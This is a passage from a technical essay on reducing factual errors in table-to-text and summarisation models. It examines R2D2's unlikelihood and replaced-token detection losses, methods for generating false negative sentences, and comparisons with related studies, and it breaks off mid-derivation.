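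The penalty also pushes each word down in proportion to its probability, so it can push harder on harmless words than on false ones. Suppose the model gives "of" a probability of 0.99 after "predecessor" and gives the wrong king, "Erishum", 0.30 after "of". The penalty then pushes "of" down more than three times as hard as "Erishum". *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026), which trains a model to move away from a "negative teacher" with flawed reasoning, raises this objection to ordinary unlikelihood training. Grammatical words occur in both good and bad reasoning, so unlearning them could damage the model's basic abilities.

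The same paper warns of exploding losses and gradients on confident tokens such as punctuation. The loss does grow without limit as $p$ approaches 1, but the push on any single logit never exceeds $\alpha$. The danger seems to lie less in the size of the push than in its target, a word that needed no correction. (There is a numerical problem as well, since a computer may round $p$ to exactly 1 and then has to take the logarithm of zero. *Pivot-SD* (2026), a training method for models that fill in masked text, clips the probability to prevent this.)

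### Penalising only the replaced words

R2D2 confines the penalty to the replacement. Let $y^-$ be a false sentence and $R$ the positions of its replaced tokens. The loss that Nan and colleagues apply to it amounts to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}} = -\sum_{t \in R} \log\bigl(1 - p_\theta(y^-_t \mid y^-_{<t}, x)\bigr) \;-\; \sum_{t \notin R} \log p_\theta(y^-_t \mid y^-_{<t}, x)$$

The first sum is the unlikelihood penalty on the false name, and the second is ordinary likelihood training on the rest of the false sentence. (The printed formula has extra terms, which vanish if each token's target value is 1, as seems the natural reading.) R2D2 adds this loss for each of $N$ false versions to the likelihood loss on the reference, then divides the total by $N+1$. Another weight balances these losses against the task of detecting replacements.

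The true and false sentences about Sargon are identical up to "predecessor of". Both losses now raise the same probabilities over that stretch, which removes the conflict described above. At the next token, the loss on the reference raises the probability of the start of "Puzur-Ashur", and the loss on the false sentence lowers the probability of "Erishum".

However, the right name gets less training than the words before it. If all $N$ false versions change the same name, every word before it receives likelihood training $N+1$ times and the right name only once. After the division, the right name has $1/(N+1)$ of the weight of each earlier word, or a quarter with three false versions. The penalties on the wrong names partly offset this if the right name is already fairly likely.

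Even a replaced span can contain correct words. The full table also lists an earlier king, Puzur-Ashur I. If he is the replacement, the false name differs from the true one only in its numeral, but the loss as written also penalises "Puzur-Ashur". Training on the reference raises the probability of those same tokens after the same words, so the two terms conflict again on a smaller scale. Penalising only from the first token that differs would avoid this.

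### After the false name

The second sum, the likelihood term, trains the model to predict the words and punctuation that follow the false name. In the Sargon sentence, only a full stop follows, so this does no harm. But if the reference had continued "Puzur-Ashur II, who reigned for eight years", the false version would read "Erishum I, who reigned for eight years". The likelihood term would then raise the probability of "eight", although Erishum reigned for 38 years.

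Replacing a name early in the sentence is worse. The published version of R2D2 illustrates the method with the sentence "Damon Hill completed 53 more laps than Michael Schumacher", in which Nan and colleagues replace Schumacher with Jean Alesi. Had they replaced Hill instead, the penalty would fall on "Jean Alesi" before the sentence contained anything false, and likelihood training would then reinforce every word of the false claim about Alesi. R2D2 selects names near the end of a sentence more often, which makes this less common, though Nan and colleagues chose that rule to give the detection task more context.

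If training lowers the probability of the wrong name from 0.30 to 0.05 and raises that of the rest of the sentence after it from 0.5 to 0.9, their product falls from 0.15 to 0.045, so the false sentence still becomes less likely. The more serious worry is that the model learns to attach facts from one row of a table to a name from another, even when it has the name right. But likelihood training on the rest of the sentence also keeps the continuation grammatical and gives the decoder some practice at carrying on after a mistake.

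In *Reasons to Reject?*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2023) trained chatbots on 1,317 written judgments of model answers. Their method, CUT, applies unlikelihood training to the inappropriate tokens in a flawed answer and likelihood training to the others, much as R2D2 does. It treats a token as inappropriate if it is much more probable when the model is given the real criticism than when it is given fake praise.

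They compared CUT with several alternatives, using GPT-4 to judge answers against those of an older OpenAI model, DaVinci003. The chat version of LLaMA 2 13B won 81% of comparisons before further training and 91% after CUT. Two alternatives applied likelihood training to the original answers, including the flawed ones, and the win rate fell to 33% and 37%. A third used corrected answers and left it at 79%. Likelihood training on flawed text therefore looks risky by itself, but much less so when training also penalises the flawed words. CUT also has a second loss term and a weight on each penalty, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the split.

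For table descriptions, how to treat the words after a false name is still an open question. Nan and colleagues varied the number and origin of their negatives and the detection task, but not how they treated these words. Leaving them out of the loss seems the safer choice, since the model already learns to write fluently from the reference.

### Leaving the correct words alone

The loss in *ED-FAITH* (Huang, Celikyilmaz and Li, 2022) has a likelihood term for every token of a correct summary and a penalty, with weight 0.1, for the marked tokens of a false one. It excludes the false summary's other tokens.

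The model trained in this experiment was an evaluation model, a version of BARTScore, which rates a summary by the probability that BART would write it from the source. It was tested on summaries of chat conversations that people had rated for faithfulness. Fine-tuning on human-written summaries raised its correlation with the ratings from 0.184 to 0.328, and unlikelihood training on three kinds of false summary raised it slightly further, to 0.344. Using only two of the kinds gave 0.335, less than either of those two gave alone, so some of the differences are probably noise. The experiment cannot show whether the penalty harms fluency, because an evaluation model does not have to write anything.

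Newer methods still penalise only selected tokens. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats only some tokens of a negative summary as hallucinated. *Pivot-SD* penalises selected tokens of a failed answer because the rest often contains valid syntax or correct algebra.

### Experiments that compare the two

In *An Analysis of the Utility of Explicit Negative Examples*, Noji and Takamura (2020) compared penalties on words with penalties on whole sentences, but for grammatical rather than factual errors. They trained small language models on Wikipedia and on ungrammatical copies of its sentences, for example with "are" in place of "is". Besides unlikelihood, they tried a margin loss, which penalises the model unless the log-probability of the correct version exceeds that of the wrong one by at least 10. They applied the margin loss either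 to the changed word or to the whole sentence.

Both margin losses improved grammar by similar amounts, but the sentence-level loss raised perplexity on ordinary text much more. On verbs separated from their subject by a clause, as in "The author that the guards like laughs", accuracy rose from 84.5% to 93.7% with the word-level loss and 93.5% with the sentence-level loss. Perplexity was 49.5 without any extra loss, 50.4 with the word-level loss and 56.4 with the sentence-level loss. The unlikelihood loss, which works on single words, gave a perplexity of 50.3 but reached only 88.7% accuracy. Even that required a very large weight of 1,000, perhaps because wrong verb forms were already too improbable for the penalty to have much effect.

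Noji and Takamura do not settle on a cause for the higher perplexity. One possible cause is that the sentence-level loss lowers the probability of good words because they follow a wrong one. In the loss formula, as with the two sentences about Sargon, everything before the changed word cancels, but the words after it do not. The penalty on these later words does not weaken until the gap reaches 10. Training with this loss also used separate batches of data, which may account for some of the difference in perplexity.

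Sentence-level losses have an advantage when a word becomes wrong only because of a later one. "No authors have ever been popular" is grammatical and "Most authors have ever been popular" is not, but nothing is wrong with "Most" until "ever" appears, so a penalty on "Most" would penalise a good opening. The imaginary sentence about Alesi's laps has the same problem.

Uehara, Ishigaki and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Contrastive Examples for Data-to-Text Generation*, applied these losses to factual errors. Their encoder-decoder generated short Japanese comments on the stock market from sequences of prices, and the comments sometimes described a rise when the market had fallen. For eight common terms, such as "rebound" and "continual fall", they listed wrong alternatives. In the unlikelihood version, the decoder receives only the true sentence, and the loss penalises the alternatives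 where the right term comes next. R2D2 treats the first replaced token the same way, but here the decoder never continues from a false word.

They measured how often the model used a wrong alternative to a term in the reference. These are the results with settings chosen to minimise that error:

| Training | Error rate | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 7.69% | 26.01 |
| Unlikelihood on the wrong term | 6.16% | 25.54 |
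| Margin on the wrong term | 6.08% | 25.90 |
| Margin on the whole sentence | 7.15% | 25.37 |

Both word-level losses cut errors by about a fifth, while the sentence-level loss cut them by much less. The sentence-level loss was also less stable. With settings chosen to recover as many of the right terms as possible, its error rate was 8.69%, higher than with likelihood training alone.

Unlike Li and colleagues, Uehara and colleagues tested both scoring and free generation, and the model that did best at scoring did not do best at generation. The unlikelihood model that most often gave the reference a higher probability than its false versions did so 93.0% of the time, but its error rate was 6.83% and its BLEU score only 23.26. Another model, which did so 92.5% of the time, made fewer errors and had a BLEU score of 25.54.

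A finance expert also compared the word-level margin model with the baseline. On 40 examples where the two models used different key terms, the expert judged the margin model more correct in 32 and the baseline more correct in 5. On 100 random examples, the counts were 19 for the margin model and 18 for the baseline, so the improvement was limited to a minority of sentences. The expert found almost no difference in fluency on either set. The expert did not rate the unlikelihood model or the sentence-level model.

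## How the negative sentences are built

R2D2's loss requires at least one false version of every reference sentence and a record of which words in it are false. The three datasets that Nan and colleagues used contain neither, and the largest has 120,761 training sentences, so they used programs to generate the negatives.

People could instead mark the real mistakes in a model's output. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), which presents a benchmark for hallucination detectors, lists the drawbacks: real hallucinations are fairly rare, appear unpredictably, vary between models and cost a lot to annotate. Inserted errors don't need to be labelled by hand, because the program that inserts them can record where they are.

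A good negative sentence is fluent, since otherwise the model can learn to reject it for its bad grammar. It is close to the true sentence, because likelihood training is most likely to leave false sentences of this kind probable. It must be false, or training will lower the probability of a correct word. It should also resemble the mistakes that models make, because the unlikelihood penalty has almost no effect on words that are already improbable.

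Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) set similar requirements for negatives in *SCOPE*, a method for training models to stay faithful to a source. The negatives should be as fluent as the model's own writing and broadly consistent with the source, apart from one or more unsupported spans.

These aims conflict. Changing one name keeps a sentence fluent and close to the original, but may leave it true. A freer rewrite is more likely to be false, but also easier to recognise as false without checking the source.

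### Another name from the same column

According to Nan and colleagues, a false sentence has a wrong entity, a wrong relation between entities, or the right parts in the wrong arrangement. They change entities because a program can find names and compare them with the table, which is much harder to do with relations.

The knowledge-based perturbation starts with a named-entity recogniser, a model that finds names in text. The program picks one name at random from the reference sentence, with a higher chance for names near the end. Suppose it picks "Puzur-Ashur II" in the sentence about Sargon. It finds this name in the "King" column and collects other kings from the same column, which in the paper's example are Erishum I, Ikunum, Sargon I and Naram-Sin. It then replaces Puzur-Ashur II with one of them and keeps every other word.

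If the source is a table, the program can rely mostly on the layout to find similar entities, because the cells in a column usually hold things of the same kind. If the source is a list of facts in the form subject, relation, object, it can look for entities that occur with the same relation.

Some of the four candidates are more useful than others. With Ikunum, the sentence makes one man both Sargon's father and his son, and with Sargon I it makes Sargon his own father, so anyone can reject these two without the table. Rejecting Erishum I or Naram-Sin requires the table. Naram-Sin is probably the hardest case because he was Sargon's grandson and reigned after him, so only "father" is plainly wrong. Nan and colleagues describe no rule for preferring the harder candidates.

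The false sentences stay very close to the originals. To test their metrics, Nan and colleagues took FeTaQA, the dataset that pairs each table with a question, and replaced every reference in its test set with a false version. The false versions still scored 84.4 out of 100 on BLEU against the originals, and 97.7 on BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words.

Swapped names also look like a realistic error for tables. When T5 had only ordinary fine-tuning, 24.9% of the names it wrote on FeTaQA were in the table but not in the reference, and 3.7% were in neither. Some of the 24.9% will be correct extra details.

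News articles have no columns from which to choose a replacement, so *CLIFF* (Cao and Wang, 2021), a system for training summarisers on false summaries, uses entity type instead. Its SWAPENT method replaces a name in the reference summary with a random name of the same type from the article, and makes one negative for each name. In one reference summary, an emaciated short-eared owl from Flintshire is recovering well, and SWAPENT changes "Flintshire" to "Bettisfield". Earlier work had allowed a place to replace a person, which makes the error much easier to spot. Entity type still restricts the replacement less than a column does, because "person" covers everyone in the article.

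Cao and Wang designed their methods after two annotators had marked the errors in 600 summaries generated by fine-tuned BART and PEGASUS, another summarisation model. More than 55% of the intrinsic errors contained a named entity, which supports swapping names. However, extrinsic errors were more common, and 58.7% of BART's summaries on XSum, the BBC dataset, had at least one. SWAPENT cannot produce such errors, because every name it inserts comes from the article.

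### Errors that are not names

A sentence can be false even when every name in it is correct. One of Cao and Wang's examples for their annotators is about Isis Academy, a school in Oxford that took its name from a stretch of the Thames and dropped it after the rise of the militant group ISIS. In the false summary, the school is named after the group. Swapping names would never produce this error, because the school and the group both appear in the article and only the relation between them is wrong. Nan and colleagues suspect that wrong relations explain most of the errors R2D2 still makes on ToTTo.

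Uehara and colleagues produced errors of this kind by swapping the words for price movements in their stock-market comments, such as writing "Nikkei gains" where the index fell. Each word needs its own list of wrong alternatives, because some pairs are compatible (a rebound is also a gain). In a Japanese report on the same work, Uehara and colleagues add that some replacement rules improved correctness more than others. Nan and colleagues object that such word lists work only in finance. Within finance, the lists cover an error that R2D2's swaps miss.

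*CO2Sum* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2021), a training method for news summarisers, finds factual words without a list by assuming that facts in a sentence help to predict what comes next. The program deletes spans of up to three words from a sentence of the reference summary, in up to three rounds, to produce many shortened versions. A small version of GPT-2 ranks these by how probable they are as text. The program then finds the article sentence that best matches the summary and, from the top-ranked versions, picks the one that makes the next article sentence most probable. It treats the words left in that version as factual and replaces words from it in the full summary with article words that have similar numerical representations. In one example, "letter" becomes "request".

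Liu and colleagues compared this with simpler replacements on CNN/Daily Mail, a set of news articles with summaries. They trained BART with a margin loss on the replaced positions rather than unlikelihood, and scored the results with two question-answering metrics, QAGS and QuestEval.

| Words replaced in the negatives | QAGS | QuestEval |
|---|---|---|
| No negatives | 70.15 | 30.68 |
| Random words | 70.72 | 30.49 |
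| Words in noun phrases | 71.18 | 30.59 |
| Names | 72.17 | 30.58 |
| Factual fragments | 72.82 | 30.66 |
| Factual fragments, new negatives during training | 73.22 | 30.79 |

On QAGS, replacing names gave about three quarters of the improvement that factual fragments gave, with a much simpler procedure. QuestEval scores hardly changed. The number of replacements mattered more. QAGS was 73.22 with 15% of the words replaced, but 69.79 with 40%, slightly worse than with no negatives. This is fairly direct evidence that negatives should stay close to the reference.

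In *Think While You Write*, Qiu, Embar and colleagues (2023) started from lists of facts in the form subject, relation, object, and changed the facts before changing the sentence. They had a large language model alter any one of the three parts, then describe the altered facts in words as close as possible to the original description. For example, the fact that Dublin is the largest city in Ireland becomes the statement that it is the national capital, which is true but unfaithful to the source. Tags mark the words that differ. R2D2's penalty would need these tags, but Qiu and colleagues used the data to train a separate model that checks sentences during generation. Nan and colleagues also say it is better to work on facts than on entities, but for tables this would require a reliable way to extract facts in any domain, which they did not have.

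### Letting a model supply the error

R2D2's model-based perturbation takes the wrong name from a T5 model with ordinary fine-tuning. The program feeds the decoder the true sentence up to the name, and the model continues it by nucleus sampling, which draws each token from the smallest set of most probable tokens that reaches a set total probability. In the paper's example, the text fed to the decoder ends in "predecessor of" and the model writes "Sargon II". The program replaces Puzur-Ashur II with this name in the reference and discards the rest of the continuation.

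A name the model has just sampled is one it is fairly likely to write, so the unlikelihood penalty on it has some force. It can also come from outside the table, as Sargon II does. The drawback is that there are far fewer of these negatives. Here are the numbers that Nan and colleagues could obtain, in total and per reference sentence. (LogicNLG pairs tables with sentences that need some inference, often comparisons.)

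| | FeTaQA | LogicNLG | ToTTo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training sentences | 7,325 | 21,873 | 120,761 |
| Knowledge-based negatives, total | 238,891 | 413,247 | 1,165,067 |
| Knowledge-based negatives, per sentence | 32.6 | 18.9 | 9.6 |
| Model-based negatives, total | 25,313 | 91,183 | 450,770 |
| Model-based negatives, per sentence | 3.5 | 4.2 | 3.7 |

The number of knowledge-based negatives grows with the size of the table. A sentence with two names, each from a column of 17 different entries, has 32 false versions if one name is replaced at a time. ToTTo probably yields fewer because each sentence typically describes only three highlighted cells, and these may be all the model receives as input.

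The model-based method yields a negative only when the model writes a wrong name, and several samples may contain the same wrong name. The model may also have already learned these sentences during fine-tuning, since Nan and colleagues do not mention holding any out. If so, it would make fewer mistakes on them than on new tables. In their experiments, models trained on the knowledge-based negatives performed better.

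Cao and Wang tried several other ways of getting a model to produce errors. The table shows how each one changes the Flintshire owl example, with the entity swap for comparison. I calculated the averages by dividing their totals by the 204,045 training articles in XSum.

| Method | How it works | What happens to the owl | Negatives per article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity swap | Replaces a name with another from the article | Moves to Bettisfield | 2.1 |
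| Mask and fill, name | Blanks out a name, which BART fills without seeing the article | Turns up in a field in South Yorkshire | 1.8 |
| Mask and fill, relation | Blanks out two grammatically linked phrases | Is found dead, in London | 1.9 |
| Regeneration, name | A summariser reads the article and continues from the words before a name | Comes from Nottinghamshire and is at a wildlife centre | 3.6 |
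| Regeneration, relation | The same, from the words before a linked pair of phrases | Comes from a former coal mine and is in care in Somerset | 4.9 |
| Low-confidence summary | A summariser writes the whole summary | Becomes a golden owl from a coal mine in Lancashire | 2.0 |

For mask and fill, Cao and Wang draw three samples per gap. They keep a sample only if the resulting negative contains a name that is in neither the article nor the reference, so this method supplies the extrinsic errors that swapping cannot. Because BART does not get the article as input, its fills can drift off topic. In one negative, an owl is dead in London but "recuperating well" at the end of the sentence, so a model can reject it without using the article. Cao and Wang therefore expect models to learn less from such negatives.

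Regeneration stays closer to the article because the summariser takes the article as input. But a person wrote the first part of the sentence, so the result still differs from what the model would produce by itself. This difference is the argument for using summaries generated entirely by the model, if a program can identify the false ones.

Cao and Wang's program keeps a summary as a negative if the model gave the first token of any name or number a probability below 0.21. In one annotated summary, about a testimonial match for the footballer Wayne Rooney, BART gave the first token of the false "Manchester City" a probability of 0.10, but gave 0.92 to "Wayne", which was correct although the article did not contain it. The program checks only the first token because the later tokens of a false name tend to have high probabilities. If unlikelihood training penalizes the whole name, it therefore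 penalizes "City" more than "Manchester", where the mistake began.

These methods also differ in how precisely they identify the false words. With a swap or a fill, the program can record exactly which words are new. With regeneration, everything after the starting words is new, and much of it may be correct. In a low-confidence summary, only the names and numbers that failed the test are marked. R2D2's penalty falls only on replaced words, so it suits swaps and fills best. When Cao and Wang tested unlikelihood training on their negatives, they penalised every token.

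### Mixing two models

Duong and colleagues wanted a method that needs no name recogniser or parser. They fine-tune a language model on half of the training data and use it to write negatives for the other half, so it has not already learned the sentences in question. While it writes, a second model sometimes takes over. This is the same model before fine-tuning, and it does not see the source, so it can only continue with whatever is generally plausible after the words so far. For each token, the program makes a random choice between the two:

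$$y_t^- \sim (1-\alpha_t)\, p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid y_{<t}^-, x) + \alpha_t\, p_{\text{LM}}(\cdot \mid y_{<t}^-), \qquad \alpha_t \sim \text{Bernoulli}(\alpha)$$

Here $p_{\theta_0}$ is the fine-tuned model and $p_{\text{LM}}$ is the model without the source. The value of $\alpha_t$ is 1 with probability $\alpha$ and 0 otherwise, so each token comes from exactly one of the two models.

One example uses a table of governors of South Carolina that lists Daniel Henry Chamberlain as number 76, taking office on December 1, 1874. At $\alpha = 0$ the description is correct. At 0.1 it adds that he was the first governor elected by popular vote, which the table does not mention. At 0.3 a Daniel P. Chamberlain wins election in 1854, and at 0.4 Chamberlain becomes the first woman elected governor in the United States. At 0.7 the subject is Danielle Hatcher Chamberlain, governor of Mississippi, and at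 0.8 the sentence is about a discovery by a Japanese amateur astronomer.

Duong and colleagues choose $\alpha$ between 0.4 and 0.6, because less noise destabilised their training and the model learned little with more. A sentence can stay on topic even when half its tokens come from a model that has never seen the table, because many tokens are easy to predict from the ones before them. For example, after "Governor of South", either model will probably write "Carolina".

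A record of which model wrote each token would not show which words are false, because the model without the source writes many harmless words and the fine-tuned model may continue a false claim that the other began. This is not a problem for Duong and colleagues, who train on the probabilities of whole sentences, but R2D2's loss would require another way to identify the false words.

### Negatives that turn out to be true

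R2D2's knowledge-based method assumes that only the original name makes the sentence true. Nan and colleagues give a counterexample from LogicNLG, a table of women's figure skating results at the 1964 Winter Olympics. Sjoukje Dijkstra came first, Regine Heitzer second and Petra Burka third. In the reference sentence, Heitzer outranked Burka. Replacing Burka with Dijkstra makes this false, but replacing her with anyone from fourth place down leaves it true. The last row shown is number 30. If the table has 30 skaters, 27 of the 28 possible replacements (excluding Heitzer herself) give a true sentence.

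Training on such a negative lowers the probability of a correct name, and the detection task teaches the model to label a true sentence as false. How often this happens depends on the dataset. In LogicNLG, any statement that follows from the table is acceptable, and many sentences are comparisons like this one. Nan and colleagues suspect that this is why R2D2 helped less there. In FeTaQA, the question usually determines which name is correct. More specific sentences also make such negatives less likely. If the sentence adds that the other skater was Canadian and finished 5.5 points behind, only Burka fits.

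Nobody seems to have counted how many of the negative sentences in R2D2's data are actually true. When Nan and colleagues replaced all the FeTaQA test references with versions meant to be false, their entailment classifier still accepted 36.2% of the replacements, compared with 86.2% of the originals. They treat this as a weakness of the classifier, which is probably mostly right, but some of the accepted sentences may have been true.

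Other methods can also produce "false" sentences that are true. Liu and colleagues choose replacements with similar meanings, and a letter that asks for something is also a request, so exchanging the two words may not make a sentence false. Cao and Wang's owl summary may have the same problem. Bettisfield is in the historic county of Flintshire, so the "false" summary is correct if the article says the owl was found in Bettisfield. Cao and Wang's confidence test is also far from perfect. Against human annotations, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 74.0 on XSum but only 40.5 on CNN/Daily Mail.

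A swap can also turn a false sentence into a true one if the reference was wrong. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use swaps this way in *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*. In one BART summary, Ban Ki-moon was elected to a second term at the United Nations in 2007. Replacing the year with 21 June 2011, another date from the article, corrected the summary. Their system generates many such swaps, and a classifier picks the best. In a sample of 95 summaries that the system changed, annotators judged 23.8% faithful before the change and 59.5% after.

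If the uncorrected summary had been a reference, the same swap would have produced a "negative" that was true, and training would have rewarded the wrong date and penalised the right one. This is a real risk on XSum, where Chen and colleagues found hallucinated names in 35.9% of 500 reference summaries and hallucinated numbers in 18.2%. They therefore created false summaries to train their classifier only from references whose names all appear in the article. The risk is lower with tables, at least in FeTaQA, where only about 6% of the names in the references are missing from the table.

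Another safeguard is to generate extra negatives and keep the least supported ones. Adams (2024), in *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record*, had a model produce many hallucinated versions of sentences from clinical summaries. One set of training examples used the version with the least support in the patient's notes. This makes the negative more likely to be false, but it probably also favours obvious errors over subtle ones.

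### Do manufactured errors resemble real ones?

*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a survey of benchmarks for hallucination detection, distinguishes natural errors, errors that researchers provoke under arranged conditions, and synthetic errors. R2D2's swaps are synthetic. Its model-based negatives are somewhere in between, since a model supplies the wrong name and a person wrote the rest of the sentence. The survey stresses that how a benchmark obtains its errors determines which errors it contains, so a good score on one kind may not carry over to another.

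In some tasks, synthetic errors clearly differ from real hallucinations. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), a study of Sinhala-to-English translation, cites a 2023 argument by Guerreiro and colleagues that synthetic errors are fundamentally different from the hallucinations of translation systems. Their categories of real hallucination include output that gets stuck repeating itself and output that has little or nothing to do with the source, and swapping a name doesn't imitate either of these.

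*HalluPeer* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence. It describes detectors for false statements in scientific peer reviews, trained only on reviews in which a language model had inserted errors. The researchers searched 1,161 real reviews by hand and found 20 hallucinations. In the best-known result, a detector built on Qwen3-32B caught all 20 but had a false alarm rate of 22.1%. If that rate is per review, the detector raised roughly 250 false alarms. The detectors' scores changed little when two other models inserted the errors.

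*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of false citations, compares synthetic ones directly with real ones. For six of nine types, statistical tests found no difference in title length, number of authors or year. According to the paper, this does not show that they are equivalent, because each type had only about 5 to 20 real examples and these features reveal little.

Even negative sentences that closely resemble a model's own errors may not teach it the intended lesson. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports an attempt to teach models to notice and fix their own arithmetic mistakes by inserting errors into their training examples. The inserted errors, about 100,000 wrong steps in the multiplication task, covered nearly all the kinds of error the models made. For Qwen2.5, the program that inserted them often had a more than 15% chance of producing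 the model's exact mistake. The models still did not learn to correct themselves. Repairing a mistake is a different aim from making it less probable, so this result is not direct evidence against unlikelihood training.

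## Training the generator to detect replaced words

R2D2 applies two losses to each false sentence. The unlikelihood loss lowers the probability of the replaced name, and the other trains the decoder to tell original words from replacements. Nan and colleagues hoped this detection task would push the model's internal representations of a true sentence and its false near-copy further apart, so that the model would write fewer false sentences.

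### Replaced token detection in ELECTRA

*ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020) introduced the task, called replaced token detection, to reduce the compute needed to pre-train models that read text. BERT learns by predicting masked words, typically 15% of the text. ELECTRA uses two models. A small generator fills the masked positions with words sampled from its own predictions. A discriminator then reads the completed sentence and estimates the probability that each token is the original. If the generator turns "The judge read the verdict" into "The judge wrote the verdict", the discriminator should mark only "wrote" as replaced. After pre-training, only the discriminator is used for other tasks.

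Detection has the advantage of giving every position a label. Clark and colleagues tested how much this matters by comparing several models on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. ELECTRA scored 85.0 with a loss on all tokens and 82.4 with a loss on only the 15% that had been masked. BERT scored 82.2. A model that predicted the identity of every token, with no detection task, scored 84.3, so most of ELECTRA's gain over BERT came from learning at every position rather than from detection.

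The generator works best at a quarter to a half of the discriminator's size. Clark and colleagues suspect that a stronger generator makes the discriminator's task too hard.

The labels in ELECTRA are correct by definition, because "original" means that the token matches the text. If the generator restores the masked word, it counts as original. R2D2 uses the same labels to stand for true and false, which works only if the replacement makes the sentence false.

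### Moving the task into a decoder

In R2D2, the model that writes the sentences is also the discriminator. The decoder reads a fixed sentence, true or false, by teacher forcing. At each step it produces a hidden state $h_t$, a list of numbers that summarises the source and the words so far. One layer turns this state into probabilities for the next token, as usual. Nan and colleagues add another, which turns it into a single probability that token $t$ is original:

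$$d_t = \sigma(w^\top h_t + b)$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are learned, and the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The experiments use T5-base, whose hidden states each have 768 numbers, so the new layer adds only 769 parameters.

Let $l_t$ be 1 if the token is original and 0 if it is a replacement. The token-level detection loss for a sentence $y$ is

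$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RD}}^{\text{token}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \bigl[\, l_t \log d_t + (1 - l_t)\log(1 - d_t) \,\bigr]$$

The sentence-level version makes one judgement, from the state at the end of the sentence. With $l = 1$ for a true sentence and $l = 0$ for a false one,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RD}}^{\text{sent}} = -\bigl[\, l \log d + (1 - l)\log(1 - d) \,\bigr]$$

ELECTRA's discriminator reads the words on both sides of a token, but R2D2's decoder has only the source and the words up to and including the token. This is enough to detect that the final name in the sentence about Sargon was replaced. When the decoder reaches "Erishum", the earlier words show that the name should be that of Sargon's son and successor, and the table lists Puzur-Ashur II as Sargon's son.

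Suppose instead that the program replaced the first name, so that the sentence began "On the Assyrian King List, Naram-Sin appears as". Nothing in the sentence is false at that point. In FeTaQA, the decoder could still detect the replacement because the question mentions Sargon. LogicNLG has no questions, so the decoder could often do little better than chance. This is why Nan and colleagues favour names near the end of the sentence.

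The token-level labels can also miss a false claim that comes after the replaced word. If the sentence goes on to call Naram-Sin the son of Ikunum, the claim is false, but "Ikunum" is still labelled "original" because the program didn't replace it. The token-level task therefore teaches the model to detect which words a program changed, and these match the false words only when the replacement comes late in the sentence. The sentence-level label is correct whichever name the program replaced.

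Names with a shared beginning cause the same kind of conflict here as in the unlikelihood loss. If Puzur-Ashur I replaces Puzur-Ashur II, the tokens of "Puzur-Ashur" follow the same words in the true and false sentences but have opposite labels. With one false version per true sentence, the best score the classifier can give these tokens is 0.5.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025) addresses the same difficulty in a detector for invented names and dates. In "born in 2002", only the final "02" may be wrong. The loss starts by scoring every token and gradually shifts to scoring only the most suspicious token in each marked phrase, so the detector can learn to respond only to the "02". The same change would let R2D2 mark only the "I" in Puzur-Ashur I.

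### One label per word or one per sentence

A token-level label marks the wrong word directly, whereas a sentence-level label only shows that the sentence contains an error, so the model has to learn from many examples which word was responsible.

Training on marked spans can help a detector locate hallucinations more than it helps the detector judge whole answers. *HARPO* (2026) compares two versions of a reward model, a model that scores answers during the training of another model. One version was trained on a single label per answer, and the other on marked spans as well. The marked spans raised the F1 score for locating hallucinations from 44.43% to 50.38%, but the score for judging whole answers only from 77.40% to 78.08%.

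R2D2 is meant to write better sentences rather than locate errors, and for that purpose the level of detail at which it detects replaced words seems to matter little. Nan and colleagues wrote in the preprint that the best configuration needed token-level detection, but in the published version they wrote that the level of detail hardly affects performance.

One likely reason is that most of the token-level labels are easy. In the sentence about Sargon, every word before the final name is original in both versions. A classifier that labeled every token "original" would be right nearly everywhere. Clark and colleagues saw something like this in a variant of ELECTRA where they trained the discriminator only after the generator had finished training. Unless the discriminator started from the generator's weights, it sometimes learned only to predict the more common label. Obeso and colleagues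 give tokens inside names and other marked phrases ten times the weight of the rest, to stop the easy tokens from dominating. Nan and colleagues describe no such weighting.

### The full objective

For a true sentence $y$ with false versions $y^{-}_1, \ldots, y^{-}_N$, R2D2 minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R2D2}} = \frac{1}{N+1}\Bigl[\lambda\Bigl(\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}(y) + \sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}(y^{-}_j)\Bigr) + (1-\lambda)\Bigl(\mathcal{L}_{\text{RD}}(y) + \sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}_{\text{RD}}(y^{-}_j)\Bigr)\Bigr]$$

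summed over the training set. The weight $\lambda$ divides the loss between writing and detecting. Nan and colleagues tried 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and 0.5 worked best. They do not start from the original T5 but from a copy with 15 epochs (passes over the data) of ordinary fine-tuning, which they found generally helps. Only the detection layer starts from random values. Each run took 5 to 20 hours on one consumer graphics card.

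Here is one training step for the Assyrian kings, with Erishum I as the only false version ($N = 1$) and $\lambda = 0.5$. The encoder reads the question and the table. The decoder then reads the true sentence and the false one, producing next-token probabilities and a detection score at every position.

Suppose each name is one token and the invented numbers from earlier still apply: the right king has a probability of 0.5, Erishum has a probability of 0.3, and the other words have a loss of 5. Suppose also that the classifier gives the right king a 0.7 chance of being original and Erishum a 0.6 chance, and that the other words add 1 to the detection loss in each sentence.

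| Loss | From the name | From the other words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, true sentence | 0.69 | 5.00 | 5.69 |
| Unlikelihood, false sentence | 0.36 | 5.00 | 5.36 |
| Detection, true sentence | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.36 |
| Detection, false sentence | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.92 |

With these settings, every row has a weight of one quarter, so the loss for this example is 3.58. Erishum contributes 0.92, the most of any name, because the classifier wrongly labeled it an original word.

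The detection loss changes the hidden state as well as the classifier. Its gradient with respect to $h_t$ is

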